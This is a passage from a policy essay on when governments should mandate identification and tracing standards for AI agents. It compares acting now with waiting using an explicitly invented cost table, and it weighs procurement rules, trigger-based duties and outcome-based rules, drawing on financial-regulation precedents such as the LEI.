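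Waiting can cause lock-in as well. If developers spend the next few years selling agents that look like ordinary browsers, customers will get used to agents that work on every website, and shops will design their defences for visitors they can't identify. A mandate in 2030 would then break products that people use every day. Those customers would blame the law, and developers would have many voters on their side.

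Voluntary adoption can also be very slow, as the twelve years that routing security needed to reach half coverage suggest.

Financial regulation shows the danger of waiting for proof. The trading halts and stability council that Chan mentions came only after the crashes of 1987 and 2008. The LEI also came after the 2008 crisis, and the EU took almost a decade from then to require it for a wide range of trades. But by the time regulators acted, they knew what had gone wrong, whereas a council created in 2005 might have watched the wrong risks.

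Lawmakers who wait for a single dramatic failure, the equivalent of a market crash, before imposing mandates might wait indefinitely. Much of the harm may instead come as thousands of small losses that add up without anyone connecting them.

### When is a two-year delay worthwhile?

Suppose lawmakers can require a single standard for agent IDs now or in two years. If they act now, there is a 50% chance that the standard fails and everyone has to switch to another, at a cost of £10 billion. After two years of testing, the chance is only 20%. Waiting therefore cuts the expected switching cost from £5 billion to £2 billion, saving £3 billion. Meanwhile, the harm that the mandate would have prevented continues. (These figures are invented.)

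| Avoidable harm per year | Expected cost of acting now | Expected cost of waiting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1 billion | £5 billion | £4 billion | Waiting |
| £1.5 billion | £5 billion | £5 billion | Neither |
| £2 billion | £5 billion | £6 billion | Acting now |

Avoidable harm is only the harm that the mandate would prevent. If agents cause £4 billion of harm a year, but scammers who would ignore the mandate cause 80% of it, the avoidable harm is £0.8 billion, and waiting costs less than imposing the mandate. The total harm from agents is therefore not enough on its own to justify an ID law.

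The table also assumes that an early standard prevents harm even if it later fails. If a failed standard prevents nothing, acting now prevents only half of the harm on average over the two years. Annual harm would then have to exceed £3 billion to justify acting now.

Entrenchment strengthens the case for acting early. If waiting lets more untraceable products spread, and converting them later costs an extra £1 billion, acting now becomes cheaper than waiting once avoidable harm exceeds £1 billion a year.

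Waiting helps only if governments learn something in the meantime. If nobody tests the competing standards, the chance of failure is still 50% after two more years of harm. The case for waiting therefore depends on following Chan's advice to monitor.

Lawmakers can also reduce the cost of a wrong choice. If switching cost £4 billion instead of £10 billion, waiting would save only £1.2 billion, and acting now would be cheaper once avoidable harm passed £0.6 billion a year. Several intermediate steps could lower the switching cost.

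### Steps short of a full mandate

A government could start by setting requirements only for the agents it buys. A health service, for example, might require IDs and activity records in every agent it uses, and suppliers that build these features for one large customer may offer them to others. If the standard fails, the health service can drop it when the contract ends, without needing a new law or having imposed costs on every small business.

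Governments are unlikely to get IDs widely adopted just by setting an example. All but three of the central banks in the countries that the Financial Stability Board reviewed had a Legal Entity Identifier, but overall coverage was still low. Governments might have more influence as counterparties. If a tax office let agents with IDs file returns, deployers would gain something from an ID even if no shop ever checked it.

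Another option is to pass a law now but have its duties start only at a set trigger. The trigger in New York's law is the developer's revenue, and in MiFID II it was in effect the trade itself. The duties in an agent law could start once a signing standard is final and independently written programs can read each other's signatures, so that the law doesn't lock in a draft standard. They could apply first to agents that place more than a certain number of orders, which would exempt a student's homemade agent.

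Companies may be able to influence whether a mandate is triggered. If duties start after a certain number of reported incidents, developers have a new reason not to report them. If duties depend on size, a company might split its agents among several subsidiaries. A count of agents' orders from payment companies would be harder to manipulate, but it would miss agents that cause trouble without buying anything.

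A law can also require an outcome without naming a protocol. For example, it could require a developer to identify the deployer of any of its agents within two days of a request backed by a court order. The developer could use signed requests, agent IDs or its own account records, and switch to a better method later. A similar rule could require model vendors to answer verified tracing requests within a set time.

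This flexibility works best when only a few people need to read the result. A court can work with four kinds of record, but it would be hard for the pottery's website to read four kinds of ID. If each developer meets an outcome rule with its own scheme, each scheme may again reach only 15% of websites, too few to make it worth supporting.

Rules on legal entity identifiers (LEIs) had a mild version of this problem. Australia let firms use either of two other international codes for reporting derivatives, and some American bank regulators kept using an identifier they already had. These choices saved companies some money but made it harder to combine records that used different codes. Lawmakers would eventually need to require a common format for agent IDs that thousands of websites must read, or require gatekeepers to translate between the main formats. They could wait to make that decision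 until the standards are more mature, but require developers and vendors to keep records and answer tracing requests now.
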